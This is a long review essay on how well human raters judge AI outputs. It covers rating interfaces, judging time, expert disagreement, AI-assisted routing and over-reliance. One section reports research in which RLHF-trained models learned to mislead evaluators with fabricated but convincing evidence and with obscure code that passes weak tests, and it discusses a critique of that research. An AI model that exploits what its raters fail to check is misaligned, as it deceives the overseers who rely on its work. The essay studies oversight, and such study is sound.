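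People can't find the faulty step just by being suspicious, though, so the figures for that task are much more convincing. People did significantly better at it with all three new displays than with plain text. Direct comparisons showed no significant differences in time. One reason for caution is that the paper gives the same overall test statistic, 13.12, for verdicts, faulty steps and time, which is probably a copying mistake.

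The new displays also put a summary of the problem's quantities beside the solution, so some of the benefit may have come from the summary rather than the layout. The diagrams suited problems with four to seven steps and one planted mistake, and few chatbot answers can be laid out so neatly. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* reports that a redesigned agent trace made reviewers somewhat faster but didn't meaningfully improve their verdicts, and raised their confidence when they were wrong.

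### Changing the display and the task together

Gooding and colleagues tested a tool that let raters choose which words to highlight. Clicking a word highlighted every occurrence of it in an article and its five summaries, so raters could quickly see what a summary had kept. The six trained annotators had used the old screen for at least six months. They worked through 500 documents with each screen, and three of them judged each document.

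Chance-corrected agreement fell from 0.59 to 0.46 with the new screen, and judgments took longer. But the task had also changed: annotators had previously picked the best of the five summaries, whereas now they ranked the best few and chose how many to include. Agreement recovered to 0.52 over the last 100 annotations, so unfamiliarity probably explains part of the drop. The study doesn't isolate the effect of highlighting from these other causes.

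Asking people whether they like a tool can give misleading answers. All six annotators in the study by Gooding and colleagues said the highlighting was useful, but the logs showed that one of them had never used it. The researchers suggest that employees may feel obliged to praise a new screen. The annotator who never used the highlighting was also the only one whose average agreement with the other annotators didn't fall. The highlights might have distracted the others, but this annotator had started with the lowest agreement and so had the least room to fall.

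Raters can't skim a video as easily as a page. In *FARPLS*, Lyu, Bai and colleagues (2024) asked 42 people to compare videos of a robot arm moving cans from a table into bins. Half used a plain screen with two videos. The other half also saw marked moments in each video and charts of any features, such as speed or distance from the table edge, that were unusual in a movement. Each person judged 105 different pairs, ten of them twice without being told.

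| Measure | Plain screen | FARPLS |
|---|---|---|
| Same choice on repeated pairs | 79% | 89% |
| Total time | 1,350 seconds | 1,877 seconds |
| Mental demand, from 1 to 7 | 3.28 | 3.00 |
| Boredom, from 1 to 7 | 4.95 | 4.19 |

The differences in consistency, time and boredom were statistically significant, but the difference in mental demand was not. If raters are equally likely to slip each time they see a pair, the rise in consistency implies that slips fell from about 12% of judgments to 6%. Each label would then give about 43% more information about the rater's own preference, but because the judgments took 39% longer, the information per hour would barely change.

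Greater consistency doesn't necessarily mean greater accuracy, and FARPLS included more than a new display. It also chose the order of the pairs, starting with varied examples to help people settle on criteria. It monitored consistency too, encouraging people who were consistent and suggesting a break to those who were not. This feedback may well make people more consistent even if they don't understand the videos any better. Both groups gave neutral answers when asked whether they had overlooked details (4.0 and 3.9 out of 7), but people can't easily tell what they have overlooked.

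*Interactive Groupwise Comparison for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kompatscher, Shi and colleagues, 2025) changes the task more radically. Its interface arranges up to about 200 short videos of a simulated robot in a circular chart, with similar behaviors next to one another. The rater selects two groups of videos and says which is closer to the desired behavior. If the groups contain four and six videos, the software turns this one judgment into six training pairs.

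Ten people who work with reinforcement learning spent 21 minutes teaching a one-legged robot to hop forward with this screen and another 21 with an ordinary comparison screen. The new screen produced 86.7% more training pairs, and the share of wrong pairs fell from 12.8% to 10.8%. The robot's average final score rose from 648 to 1,043, but the researchers don't claim statistical significance with so few people. Participants found the new screen harder to use, and the one who got the highest score with it also called it more mentally demanding.

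As with pairs drawn from a single ranking, the amount of information increased less than the number of pairs. The error rate may also have been lower because the questions were easier, since raters could choose groups that were obviously different.

The paper's main result, a 69% improvement in the robot's performance, comes from simulated raters on six tasks. These raters used the true scores, which human raters don't have, to decide which groups to compare. When every method had to supply the same number of pairs, groups chosen by an algorithm did worse than ordinary comparisons, while groups chosen by the simulated rater did better, but not significantly. Choosing informative comparisons may therefore matter more than judging many videos at once.

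### Which effects recur?

| Display | People | Same question as the plain version? | Time | Errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linked claims (Shi and colleagues) | 160 | Yes | Longer | Fewer |
| AI-chosen highlights (Nguyen and colleagues) | 63 | Yes | Shorter | More on wrong answers, fewer on right ones |
| Selected paragraphs (Irons and colleagues) | 108 | Yes | Shorter | No clear change |
| Step-by-step reasoning (Zhou and colleagues) | 125 | Yes | No clear change | Fewer |
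| Robot features and feedback (Lyu and colleagues) | 42 | Yes, with other changes | Longer | More consistent |
| Rater-chosen highlights (Gooding and colleagues) | 6 | No | Longer | Less agreement |
| Groups of behaviors (Kompatscher and colleagues) | 10 | No | Fixed | Slightly fewer, untested |

The most consistent result is that raters took longer when displays gave them more to look at, such as lists of claims or charts of robot features, and less time when displays cut the material or directed their attention to parts of it. In *PREFAB*, Moon, Melhart and colleagues (2026) report a similar saving when 25 people labeled their own emotions after playing a video game. Labeling only selected moments reduced participants' workload, and in some conditions their time, without making the labels worse.

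Gains in accuracy are less consistent. Shi et al. and Zhou et al. both found them when a display lined up what a rater needed to compare. But the two tasks have little in common, and only Shi et al. tested comparisons of ordinary chatbot answers. Their gain of 4.7 points comes from ten pairs of answers, so it could be larger or smaller with a different ten. A replication would need many more pairs, not just more raters, and preferably reference labels from people who had time to check the facts.

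There is even less evidence on workload. Workload fell in the two studies that removed material. Lyu and colleagues found no significant change, and the experts who compared groups of behaviors said their work had become harder. Shi and colleagues didn't use a workload questionnaire, so apart from the extra 18 seconds, we don't know how much effort DxHF saves or adds. Some participants said DxHF spared them from comparing everything in their heads, while others found the additional information distracting.

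## What happens to time and accuracy as tasks grow harder?

Most of the judgments described so far took between ten seconds and ten minutes, but judging professional work can take hours. In *GDPval*, OpenAI's test of AI models on tasks from 44 occupations, professionals compared AI-made documents, spreadsheets and slide decks with a human expert's version (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025). Assessing a piece of work took an average of 109 minutes. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (Kim, Yoon and colleagues, 2026), 45 scientists judged the criticisms that human and AI reviewers had made of 82 papers from *Nature* and its sister journals. A scientist took about 4.3 hours to work through one paper's reviews.

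The table compares these times with shorter ones and includes two new sources. *LLMs as Span Annotators* (2025) timed crowd workers as they marked errors in texts generated from data. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) timed people as they checked computer programs and answers to reading questions.

| Judgment | Time | Source and year |
|---|---|---|
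| Rate a photo caption | About 10 seconds | *Modeling Image-Caption Rating from Comparative Judgments*, 2026 |
| Label a pair of sentences | 13 seconds (median) | *What Can We Learn from Collective Human Opinions*, 2020 (historical) |
| Compare two chatbot answers | 56 to 57 seconds (mean) | He and colleagues, 2026 |
| Comment on problems in a story | 82 seconds (median) | *Help Me Write a Story*, 2025 |
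| Compare two legal documents | 1.9 minutes (median) | Yang and colleagues, 2026 |
| Mark errors in a text generated from data | 2.2 minutes (mean) | *LLMs as Span Annotators*, 2025 |
| Check an answer about a long story | 3 minutes (the limit) | Wen and colleagues, 2024 (historical) |
| Compare two short stories | 5.2 minutes (median) | *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?*, 2026 |
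| Compare two long answers based on a document | 7 minutes | CH-Wang and colleagues, 2025 |
| Check a program | 9 minutes (mean, with a limit of 10) | Wen and colleagues, 2024 (historical) |
| Assess a piece of professional work | 109 minutes (mean) | Patwardhan and colleagues, 2025 |
| Judge all the criticisms of a research paper | 4.3 hours (mean) | Kim and colleagues, 2026 |

The longest time is about 1,500 times the shortest, but the table doesn't show how long each judgment should take. The lawyers spent less time comparing two legal documents than crowd workers spent marking errors in one generated text, probably because the lawyers skimmed. The times also depend on what is counted as one judgment. A scientist judged about 35 criticisms per paper, so each took roughly seven minutes, about as long as comparing two long chatbot answers.

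### When checking costs nearly as much as it saves

In *GDPval*, a professional needed an average of 404 minutes to do a task by hand, so reviewing took about 27% as long as doing. Patwardhan and colleagues use a simple formula to estimate the total time when an expert tries a model first and redoes the work if the result isn't good enough:

T = M + R + (1 − w)H

GPT-5 took about 4.5 minutes per task, 90 times faster than a person. Its work beat the human expert's 39% of the time, and the paper uses this figure for w, the share of the model's work that the expert accepts. With the time to review the model's work and redo rejected tasks by hand, the total comes to 360 minutes per task, only 11% less than doing everything by hand. The expert saves time only if w is greater than (M + R)/H, or about 28%, where M is the model's working time, R is the review time, and H is the time to do the task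 by hand.

If a better model raised w to 80%, the total would fall to 194 minutes, and more than half of that would be review. So as models improve, review takes up a larger share of the time, unless people also learn to check the work faster.

These estimates are rough. The 404 minutes come from the professionals' own estimates, which other experts checked, but another table in the paper gives a mean of 9.5 hours for the same set of tasks. The review time was measured when each grader first saw a task, so it includes time spent learning what the task was. Using the win rate for w understates how often the model's work is usable, because graders most often described GPT-5's losing work as "acceptable but subpar". But the formula also favors the model by leaving out the harm done when a reviewer accepts bad work. Graders called about 3% of the losing work catastrophic.

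### Disagreement among experts

Experts still disagreed after spending nearly two hours on a comparison. Patwardhan and colleagues report that experts agreed with one another 71% of the time, about as often as researchers had when comparing short summaries. When other experts reviewed a sample of comparisons that GPT-5 had lost, 23% of their ratings favored GPT-5's version.

Agreement between experts depends heavily on what they have to decide. In the study by Kim and colleagues, pairs of scientists agreed 85.8% of the time on whether a criticism was correct, but only 59.9% of the time on whether it was significant, marginal or not significant. Scientists can check whether a criticism is correct by reading the paper, but have to decide for themselves how much it matters. Cohen's kappa was low for both correctness (0.28) and significance (0.31), but Gwet's AC1, which also corrects for chance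 agreement and is less sensitive to lopsided answers, was 0.82 for correctness and 0.44 for significance.

Scoring whole pieces of work leads to even more disagreement. In *Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines* (2026), trained graders scored the same answers to business-school cases, and only 46.7% of pairs were within ten percentage points of each other. The scoring guides they wrote from the same materials had 10.7 criteria on average, and two graders' guides typically differed in length by between three and four criteria. In *Skill-Augmented AI Agents for Medical Research Analysis* (2026), two experts' quality ratings differed by an average of 0.67 points, more than the 0.39-point gap between the AI systems being compared. The sample was small, but a gap of that size would be hard to detect when raters disagree this much.

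Some of this disagreement arises because reviewers see the same fault but apply different standards for whether it counts. *One note in three* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) looked for errors in clinical notes that AI software had drafted from consultations. When the researchers replaced a strict instruction to the AI reviewer with a lenient one and changed nothing else, the share of suspected errors it upheld rose from 9.3% to 79.0%. A physician on the research team judged nine suspected errors that the strict review had rejected and considered all nine genuine. An interface can reduce such disagreement by stating the standard on the screen.

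Researchers sometimes deal with disagreement by leaving out the disputed items. *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026) used AI-written proofs of research-level mathematics that two or three mathematicians had refereed, and kept only the proofs on which the referees agreed. It also excluded proofs from one especially error-prone AI system, which left 16 proofs, 13 of them flawed. Leaving out disputed proofs makes the reference labels more trustworthy, but it probably removes the proofs that are hardest to judge. Reviewers are therefore likely to be more accurate on the remaining proofs than on research proofs in general.

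### Training on human approval

Hard tasks are a particular problem for training because a model can learn from raters' mistaken judgments. The best-known experiment on this, by Wen and colleagues, is two years old and used models far weaker than today's, but it measured people's accuracy directly.

The researchers used two tasks with known answers. In the first, a model chose between two answers to a question about a story of roughly 5,000 tokens and argued for its choice. In the second, it wrote a program to solve a coding challenge. Thirty-five people, most of them teachers, writers, editors or students, judged the answers to the reading questions. They had three minutes per question and could consult the story. Ten students of computer science or electronic engineering judged the programs. They had ten minutes per program and could write their own tests and run the code. Both groups judged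 outputs from before and after training without knowing which were which.

During training, the researchers used an automatic reward in place of human approval. For the reading questions, they tried two reward models, one trained on people's verdicts on similar arguments and the other on general preferences from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare chatbots. They rewarded any program that passed the two easiest tests, because people in a pilot study had written only 2.4 simple tests on average.

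| Task and reward | Wrong verdicts, before and after | Wrong outputs accepted, before and after | Rise in approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, verdicts on similar arguments | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% | 6.0 points |
| Reading, general preferences | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% | 9.4 points |
| Programming, two easiest tests | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% | 14.3 points |

The models barely got better at the tasks, but readers approved of their work more often. Readers judged the work only slightly better than chance before the models were trained, and worse than chance after training with the first reward model.

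The extra errors weren't due to carelessness. The readers used their full three minutes before and after training. The programmers spent slightly longer on the later programs (558 seconds, compared with 540) and wrote slightly more tests. The error rate rose by nearly half while the time spent barely changed, so a time log would not have revealed the problem.

Wen and colleagues also examined how the outputs misled people. The reading model made up evidence both before and after training, but after training the evidence was more convincing, with plausible statistics and quotations. Before training, the model sometimes began by defending one answer and ended by defending the other, which made its errors easier to spot. Wrong programs written after training had fewer helper functions and more tangled logic, so people stopped trying to follow the code and relied on their tests. Some of these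 programs passed all three to five tests that a person wrote, whereas wrong programs from before training typically failed the first.

### Did the training setup cause the effect?

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll argue in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* that flaws in the training setup may explain much of the result. They found that the code cut the stories given to the model so short that 86% to 88% of the questions became unanswerable, according to a check by GPT-4o. The reward models never received the story, so they couldn't score answers against it. When they reran the original setup, the trained model gave the same letter, A or B, about 98% of the time.

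They then repeated the training with general preferences, using a newer model, Llama 3.1, and giving both the model and the reward model the whole story. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas it had stayed near 50% in the original experiment. When they cut the story short again but kept the newer model, accuracy barely rose. They reran only one of the three settings and didn't repeat the human study. They also found that the code truncated about a third of the programming problems and limited programs to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense code.

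*Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, a LessWrong version of the critique, includes a reply from the original researchers. They withheld the story from the reward model on purpose, to imitate people who don't have time to check a long article. They also say that popular training software often shortens texts, and that many companies can't afford to train on long ones.

The critique greatly weakens the claim that ordinary training makes models misleading, at least for reading questions. It doesn't change the finding that people accepted more of the wrong outputs, even though they had the full story and tried just as hard. The reply to the critique is only partly convincing, because a hurried person can still look up a passage, while a reward model that never receives the story can't. But if raters really don't open the source, a reward model trained on their labels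 will learn much the same thing as one that never receives the story.

Wen and colleagues also trained models using the true answers as the reward. Those models improved at the tasks, and their wrong outputs misled people far less often. This suggests that much of the harm came from rewards that didn't match correctness, whatever caused the mismatch.

### Solutions that are easier to check

Rewarding a model for correct answers doesn't guarantee that people can check them. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) kept the task and time limit the same and varied how they trained the model that wrote the solutions. Seventy-five people judged solutions to grade-school math problems, with 45 seconds per solution and no paper or calculator. Their 15,983 judgments covered a balanced mix of right and wrong solutions.

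When one model was trained only to reach the right answer, it got much better at math, but its solutions grew longer, worked through each problem in several ways and eventually became almost unintelligible. People judged these solutions more slowly and less accurately than solutions from before the training. The solutions became harder to judge because the training didn't reward readability, not because it rewarded fooling people.

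The researchers then tried to train for readability. They trained a much smaller model, the verifier, to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones, and rewarded the larger model for correct solutions that the verifier scored as convincing. In a second role, the larger model was rewarded for convincing but incorrect solutions, which gave the verifier harder examples to learn from. Over several rounds, people became faster and more accurate at judging the solutions from the first role. By the end, these solutions were as easy to judge as those from before training, and more of them were correct. Training for readability still produced a model that solved fewer problems than the one trained only for correctness.

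The wrong solutions from the second role also became harder for people to spot. This was a pilot study with ten people, who saw the rounds in order over a month, and the researchers warn that learning or fatigue may have affected the result.

A more recent experiment suggests that an explanation may add little when people can check the answer themselves. In *Justified or Just Convincing?* (Zhu, Truong and colleagues, 2026), 19 university students judged answers to competition-level math problems, with a suggested limit of three minutes and a cut-off at four. They were right 83.6% of the time when they saw only the answer and 80.9% when they also saw the model's reasoning. Each student made eight judgments in each condition, so the gap is about four judgments in total and could easily be chance.

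The students in the study by Zhu and colleagues did better than those in the study by Zhou and colleagues, who judged easier school problems from plain text. Zhu and colleagues had admitted only students who passed a test of similar judgments, and gave them plenty of time. Accuracy therefore isn't always lower on harder problems, and comparing it across studies is little help in judging difficulty.

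Zhu and colleagues also used AI raters to test how training affects explanations. They looked at wrong answers to school math problems that a rater had accepted without seeing the reasoning. Once the raters had read the reasoning, they rejected 71.7% of such answers from the model before preference training and 60.2% after it. The researchers suggest that more polished writing may have hidden the errors. But a better model gets the easy problems right, so its remaining mistakes may be harder to spot however it writes.

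### What can an interface fix?

People miss errors because they have too little time, they lack the necessary knowledge, or training has made a wrong output look right. An interface can help most with the lack of time. The stories in the study by Wen and colleagues ran to about 3,750 words, which would take 15 minutes to read at 250 words a minute, but the readers had only three minutes. A display that took them straight to the relevant passage might have prevented many errors, as long as it included everything they needed.

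A developer can also allow more time. If errors are random, a verdict that is wrong 42.9% of the time carries about 0.015 bits of information. Allowing 15 minutes instead of three would cut verdicts per hour to a fifth, so each would have to carry five times as much information to keep the hourly total the same. That requires an error rate of about 34%. Careful readers could probably do better than that, since the reference labels came from people without a time limit.

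Most studies set a single time limit, so they provide little direct evidence on the effect of time limits. *Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints* (2026) varied the time available and found that people with enough time were better at judging the relevance, trustworthiness and stance of sources. Judging sources requires similar reading to checking an AI's work, though the tasks are not the same.

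More time doesn't help raters who lack the knowledge a task requires. An interface can show them a definition or a source document, but it can't give a crowd worker a physicist's expertise. It can also send an item to the right specialist, as Kim and colleagues did by matching scientists to papers in their own subfields. AI comments might supply some of the missing knowledge, though raters may then repeat the AI's mistakes.

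A better display can backfire when an output only looks right, as the AI's highlights did in the study by Nguyen and colleagues. It is safer to show evidence that the model didn't write, such as the original passage beside a quotation. For programs, the interface could run difficult tests instead of relying on the few simple ones people think of. Much of the remedy still lies in training, because an interface can't stop a model from learning to exploit whatever its raters don't check.

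These causes also make one another worse. A person with no time to open the source has to judge the argument by how it sounds, so a convincing argument does more harm. An experiment to separate the causes would need to show the same outputs, from both before and after training, to people with different amounts of time and expertise.

### Checking the statement instead of the proof

In mathematics, software can take over most of the checking. The program Lean, for example, checks each step of a proof written as code. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) explains that if a proof passes and uses no unproved assumptions, it can be wrong only if the checker is wrong. A person still has to confirm that the formal statement and its definitions mean what the mathematician intended. This takes much less work than checking the proof, because the statement and definitions are usually far shorter.

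Suppose a mathematician wants a proof that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, but the formal statement says "two numbers" instead of "two primes". Lean would accept a proof of this trivial claim, and only someone who read the statement carefully would notice the error. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* says that such mismatches "are not rare". It also describes an audit that rejected 19 of 44 passing proofs because they used a placeholder that makes Lean assume the result. A person doesn't have to search for this placeholder, since Lean can list every assumption a proof relies on.

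Checking a mathematical paper by reading it is much harder. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) describes eleven AI-generated papers that OpenAI released, each on a major problem. OpenAI's internal review missed a significant mistake in every one. A checking tool found the mistakes and outside experts confirmed them, but the papers' main conclusions survived correction.

Formal checking saves time, and persuasive writing can't influence it, but someone still needs the knowledge to recognize a wrong definition. It also works only when people can state exactly what would make a result correct. They can't do this for most of the judgments in the table, such as which of two stories is better.

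## Does AI assistance save raters work or change their mistakes?

Most judgments have no equivalent of Lean, so developers use AI models to help with the checking, through either routing or assistance. With routing, the AI judges every item and people judge only those where its confidence is low. With assistance, a person still judges the item but first sees some of the AI's work, such as search results, a critique or a verdict. Displays that split answers into claims are a milder kind of assistance, and automatic screening of an agent's actions is a kind of routing.

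In the train example, an AI might be 95% sure that answer B gets the arrival time wrong. Under routing, its judgment would be final and no rater would see the question. If it were only 55% sure, a rater would work out the arrival time. With assistance, a rater would work it out in both cases, but might see the AI's calculation on the screen.

Routing, which sends raters only the cases the AI is unsure about, can save most of the work when the AI's confidence is a good guide to its accuracy. Assisting raters on the cases they judge often saves no time, and raters who see the AI's verdict tend to avoid some of their own mistakes but adopt some of the AI's.

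### Sending people only the doubtful items

*Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) tested both methods at Google DeepMind. Raters used web searches to decide whether each of 1,918 sentences from Gemini's answers was accurate. The reference labels were the majority verdicts of three raters specially trained in fact-checking.

The AI was a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro trained to split a sentence into claims, search the web, select quotations, reason about them and give a verdict. The researchers ran it 50 times on each sentence, discarded badly formatted outputs and took the most common verdict. The AI's confidence was the share of the remaining runs that produced this verdict. For example, if 24 of 40 usable runs produced the verdict "accurate", the final verdict would be "accurate" with a confidence of 0.6.

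The AI was right about 87.7% of the sentences. Individual crowd workers were right 75.1% of the time, and majority votes 80.6% (an appendix gives 84.7% for the same votes). But on the 280 sentences where the AI's confidence was 0.62 or lower, it was right only 60.5% of the time, against 71.3% for the majority votes. Giving those sentences to people therefore raised overall accuracy by

(280/1,918) × (71.3 − 60.5) = 1.6 points

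to 89.3%. When raters also saw the AI's search results and selected quotations, their majority votes on the 280 sentences were right 84.5% of the time, and overall accuracy reached 91.3%.

The next table shows the estimated rater time for each method, based on 5.5 ratings per sentence, the average in the study's first wave. Raters made 25.2 ratings an hour in that wave and 14.8 an hour when they later worked with evidence.

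| Method | Accuracy | Sentences people judge | Rater hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 87.7% | 0 | 0 |
| People alone, majority vote | 80.6% | 1,918 | 419 |
| Routing, no assistance | 89.3% | 280 | 61 |
| Routing, with evidence | 91.3% | 280 | 104 |

Routing cut the number of sentences raters had to check by 85% and still gave better labels than people alone or the AI alone. The 61-hour figure is probably too low, since the remaining sentences are likely to take longer than average to check. Jain and colleagues chose the 0.62 threshold using the same sentences on which they measured accuracy, which makes the result look slightly better than it is.

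*Double Triangle Annotation*, a 2026 paper on labeling historical documents, cites earlier work that cut costs by 50% to 96% by having people relabel only the items whose labels had the lowest confidence. But these savings are worth having only if the confident labels are right. *Evaluating Decision Models for Text Annotation in Computational Social Science* (2026) set a modest test for this: on the median task, labels with a confidence of at least 0.9 had to be 85% accurate and cover 15% of the items. It concluded that the confident labels were not accurate enough to keep without further checks.

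### Which kinds of help mislead raters?

A rater over-relies on an AI by accepting wrong advice and so doing worse than without it, and under-relies by failing to use advice that is right. To measure this, Jain and colleagues split the sentences by whether the AI's verdict was correct. Overall accuracy is then a weighted sum:

accuracy = a × q₁ + (1 − a) × q₀

Here a is the share of items the AI gets right, q₁ is the raters' accuracy on those items, and q₀ is their accuracy on the items the AI gets wrong. If q₀ is lower with assistance than without it, raters are over-relying on the AI. Jain and colleagues treat any q₁ below 100% as under-reliance.

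Ten separate groups of about 72 raters each rated the 280 doubtful sentences. One group worked without assistance, and each of the others saw a different selection of the AI's output. The table shows the statistically significant differences from the unassisted group.

| What raters saw | When the AI was right | When the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Search results | No clear change | No clear change |
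| Search results and selected quotations (evidence) | Better | No clear change |
| Evidence and reasoning, without a verdict | Better | No clear change |
| Verdict alone | Better | No clear change |
| Verdict and confidence | Better | Worse |
| Evidence, reasoning and verdicts, with or without confidence | Better | Worse |
| Two full outputs arguing for opposite verdicts | No clear change | No clear change |

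Raters over-relied on the AI when they saw its verdict with a supporting argument or confidence score. The screen warned them that the information could be misleading, but the warning evidently didn't prevent this.

Evidence alone did best. Raters who saw it were right on 79.3% of the sentences the AI got right and 64.0% of those it got wrong, so their overall accuracy was

0.605 × 79.3 + 0.395 × 64.0 = 73.3%

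which matches the published figure. For unassisted raters, the two accuracies were 71.3% and 61.5%, and the same weights give 67.4%. The caption of the paper's chart puts the unassisted baseline at 69.3%, but its appendix says 67.3%, which fits the arithmetic. Evidence therefore improved accuracy by about six points, rather than the four that a reader would get from the caption. Most of the gain came from sentences on which the AI was right.

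Raters who saw the evidence, reasoning and verdicts were right 86% of the time when the AI was right. Their overall accuracy was 69.8%, which implies they were right only about 45% of the time when the AI was wrong, down from 61.5%. They were slightly more accurate than unassisted raters but made different mistakes.

A developer can also use the weighted sum to judge when to show the verdict. If q₁ and q₀ stayed the same however often the AI was right, raters would be more accurate with the full output than with evidence alone once the AI was right on more than about 74% of items. But above about 76%, the AI's own verdicts would be more accurate than raters with either kind of help, so showing raters the verdict would be the best choice only between those two figures. Both rates would surely change with the items, so the exact percentages mean little, but the argument is a good reason to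 choose the routing rule before choosing the assistance.

Jain and colleagues offered some raters a bonus equal to their hourly pay if they reached 80% accuracy. Unassisted raters did somewhat better on the sentences the AI got wrong, but raters who saw the AI's reasoning and verdicts still over-relied on them.

These measures have weaknesses. A rater who saw only search results never learned the AI's verdict, so a mistake can't have come from distrusting it. Jain and colleagues acknowledge that the quotations may be sound even when the AI draws the wrong conclusion from them.

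*An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) defines the terms differently, counting a missed error in a flawed AI output as over-reliance and a needless correction of a sound one as under-reliance. These are the misses and false alarms of signal detection theory. They include mistakes that people would have made without advice. In the DeepMind study, where the AI's verdict on a sentence was wrong, unassisted raters were also wrong 38.5% of the time. Those mistakes would be wrongly attributed to the AI in a raw count.

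### Practiced raters gained nothing

Evidence no longer made a significant difference to accuracy once raters got better at the task. In a later wave, Jain and colleagues recruited from the same pool, whose members had done more fact-checking by then. Unassisted accuracy on the doubtful sentences had risen from 67.3% to 74.1%, a slightly larger gain than evidence had brought earlier. Raters who saw everything, including verdicts and confidence, were right only 70.0% of the time, significantly less than unassisted raters.

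Practice may also explain much of the two-point gap between the headline result of 91.3% with evidence and the 89.3% with unassisted ratings. The unassisted ratings behind the 89.3% came from the first wave, while the ratings made with evidence came from a later round that was open to people who had already taken part. In the last wave, which tested both conditions at once, routing reached 90.3% with unassisted majority votes and 90.5% with evidence.

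### Does assistance make raters faster?

The number of ratings per hour fell sharply after the first wave of the DeepMind study, but several things changed at once.

| Wave | Ratings per hour | Sentences | Assistance |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 25.2 | All 1,918 | None |
| Second | 14.2 | 611 with confidence of 0.75 or lower | None in one group, various kinds in nine |
| Evidence follow-up | 14.8 | The same 611 | Evidence |
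| Last | 13.0 | All 1,918 | None in one group, various kinds in three |

These figures don't isolate how much the assistance itself slowed raters down. The second and third rows cover harder sentences than the first, the second and fourth average assisted and unassisted groups together, and the raters in the last wave had more practice. Assisted raters also had to say how helpful the AI had been, which takes a little time.

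A chart in the appendix allows a fairer comparison because it covers the same 280 sentences in the same wave. Every form of assistance increased the mean time per sentence, and search results alone increased it most. The paper's text gives no times, so the size of these increases is less certain than their direction.

Showing raters evidence can be worthwhile even if it slows them down. Raising accuracy from 67.3% to 73.3% increases the information in a rating from 0.088 to 0.163 bits, by the formula for information per judgment. Raters would therefore provide more information per hour with evidence as long as each rating took less than about 1.8 times as long. Even if evidence caused the whole drop from 25.2 to 14.8 ratings an hour, each rating took only 1.7 times as long. Practiced raters gained no accuracy from evidence, so any extra time it took them was wasted.

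AI suggestions have saved time in some labeling tasks. When *AnnoABSA* (2026) tested them on identifying what a review praises or criticizes, mean time per example fell from 34.8 seconds to 24.2, though the test used only eight paired measurements. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025), annotators doing subjective tasks were no faster with suggestions, contrary to what the researchers predicted. They also had to rate the quality of each suggestion, which may have hidden a small saving.

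One plausible reason for the difference is that suggestions save time when much of the work is entering the answer. A fact-checker answers with a single click, so the AI's output saves little entry time and adds reading.

Assistance can also make a task feel easier without making it faster. In *Can LLMs Assist Annotators in Identifying Morality Frames?* (2025), a small study of social media posts about vaccination, annotators said that AI labels and explanations greatly reduced their cognitive load. This helps over a long day, but annotators would also find the task easier if they had stopped checking the AI's answers.

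### Harder and more varied tasks

Fact-checking suits this approach because people can look up what the AI missed. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, May 2026) reports a broader test, with 1,886 questions on expert knowledge, facts, long documents, reasoning puzzles and deception by AI assistants. The AI was GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model. About 420 crowd workers answered without assistance from the researchers, though they could use the web and even other AI tools as long as they didn't rely on AI alone.

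The AI answered 68.9% of the 952 test questions correctly, and majority votes were right on 49.9%. The best routing rules reached 69.3%, about four more correct answers than the AI alone. The study was far too small to distinguish that difference from chance.

Routing could not have helped much, since people were right and the AI wrong on only 8.9% of questions. The AI's confidence was also a poor way to find those questions. On the deception tasks, its confidence was no higher for right answers than for wrong ones, so no threshold could have separated the two.

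Xu and colleagues then focused on 122 test questions on which the AI had low confidence. One group of workers saw the AI's two most likely answers with brief explanations. Another group used subtask delegation, in which the AI split each question into parts, sent the low-confidence parts to people for help, and combined the results.

| Method | All 122 questions | 46 the AI got right | 76 the AI got wrong |
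|---|---|---|---|
| No assistance | 28.4% | 43.5% | 19.3% |
| Two suggested answers | 38.3% | 60.9% | 24.6% |
| Subtask delegation | 26.3% | 35.8% | 20.5% |

The AI alone was right on 37.7% of these questions, so unassisted workers were less accurate than the AI even where its confidence was lowest. In the DeepMind study, unassisted raters were more accurate than the AI in such cases, which is why routing worked.

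The two suggestions helped significantly only when the AI was right. When it was wrong, 61% of answers still followed one of its suggestions. Xu and colleagues call this over-reliance, but it wouldn't count as such under the definition Jain and colleagues use, because accuracy on those questions was slightly higher than without assistance. The suggestions are better described as passing on some of the AI's knowledge without helping people correct its mistakes.

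Subtask delegation failed on every deception question. In one conversation, an AI tutor was secretly trying to get a user to click a malicious link. GPT-5-mini split the conversation into ten subtasks about gardening, with none about whether the tutor was behaving suspiciously.

An overlapping team ran a larger study, *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026), which gathered 35,613 judgments from 416 raters on 3,957 questions related to AI safety. The team chose tasks on which both people and AI models make many mistakes. Claude Sonnet was right 65.3% of the time, and the most common answer among three unassisted raters was right 62.5% of the time.

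People and Sonnet made different mistakes. People were right and Sonnet wrong on 12.7% of questions, which Shi, Christ and colleagues call the opportunity. Sonnet was right and people wrong on 15.5%, which they call the risk. A perfect router would capture all of the opportunity and none of the risk, raising accuracy from Sonnet's 65.3% to 78.0%. But across 260 combinations of datasets, confidence measures and human or AI answers, real routers averaged 0.3 points below the better of the human and AI answers, even when the researchers picked the best routing rule for each combination after seeing the test results.

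AI assistance made raters less useful as a check on the AI. The table covers raters who saw up to three of Sonnet's answers with explanations and raters who did subtasks with Gemini.

| Measure | Three suggested answers (Sonnet) | Subtasks (Gemini) |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on all questions | 62.5% to 61.7% | 62.5% to 64.5% |
| Accuracy when the AI was right | Up 7.3 points | Up 11.5 points |
| Accuracy when the AI was wrong | 36.7% to 20.6% | 36.2% to 21.8% |
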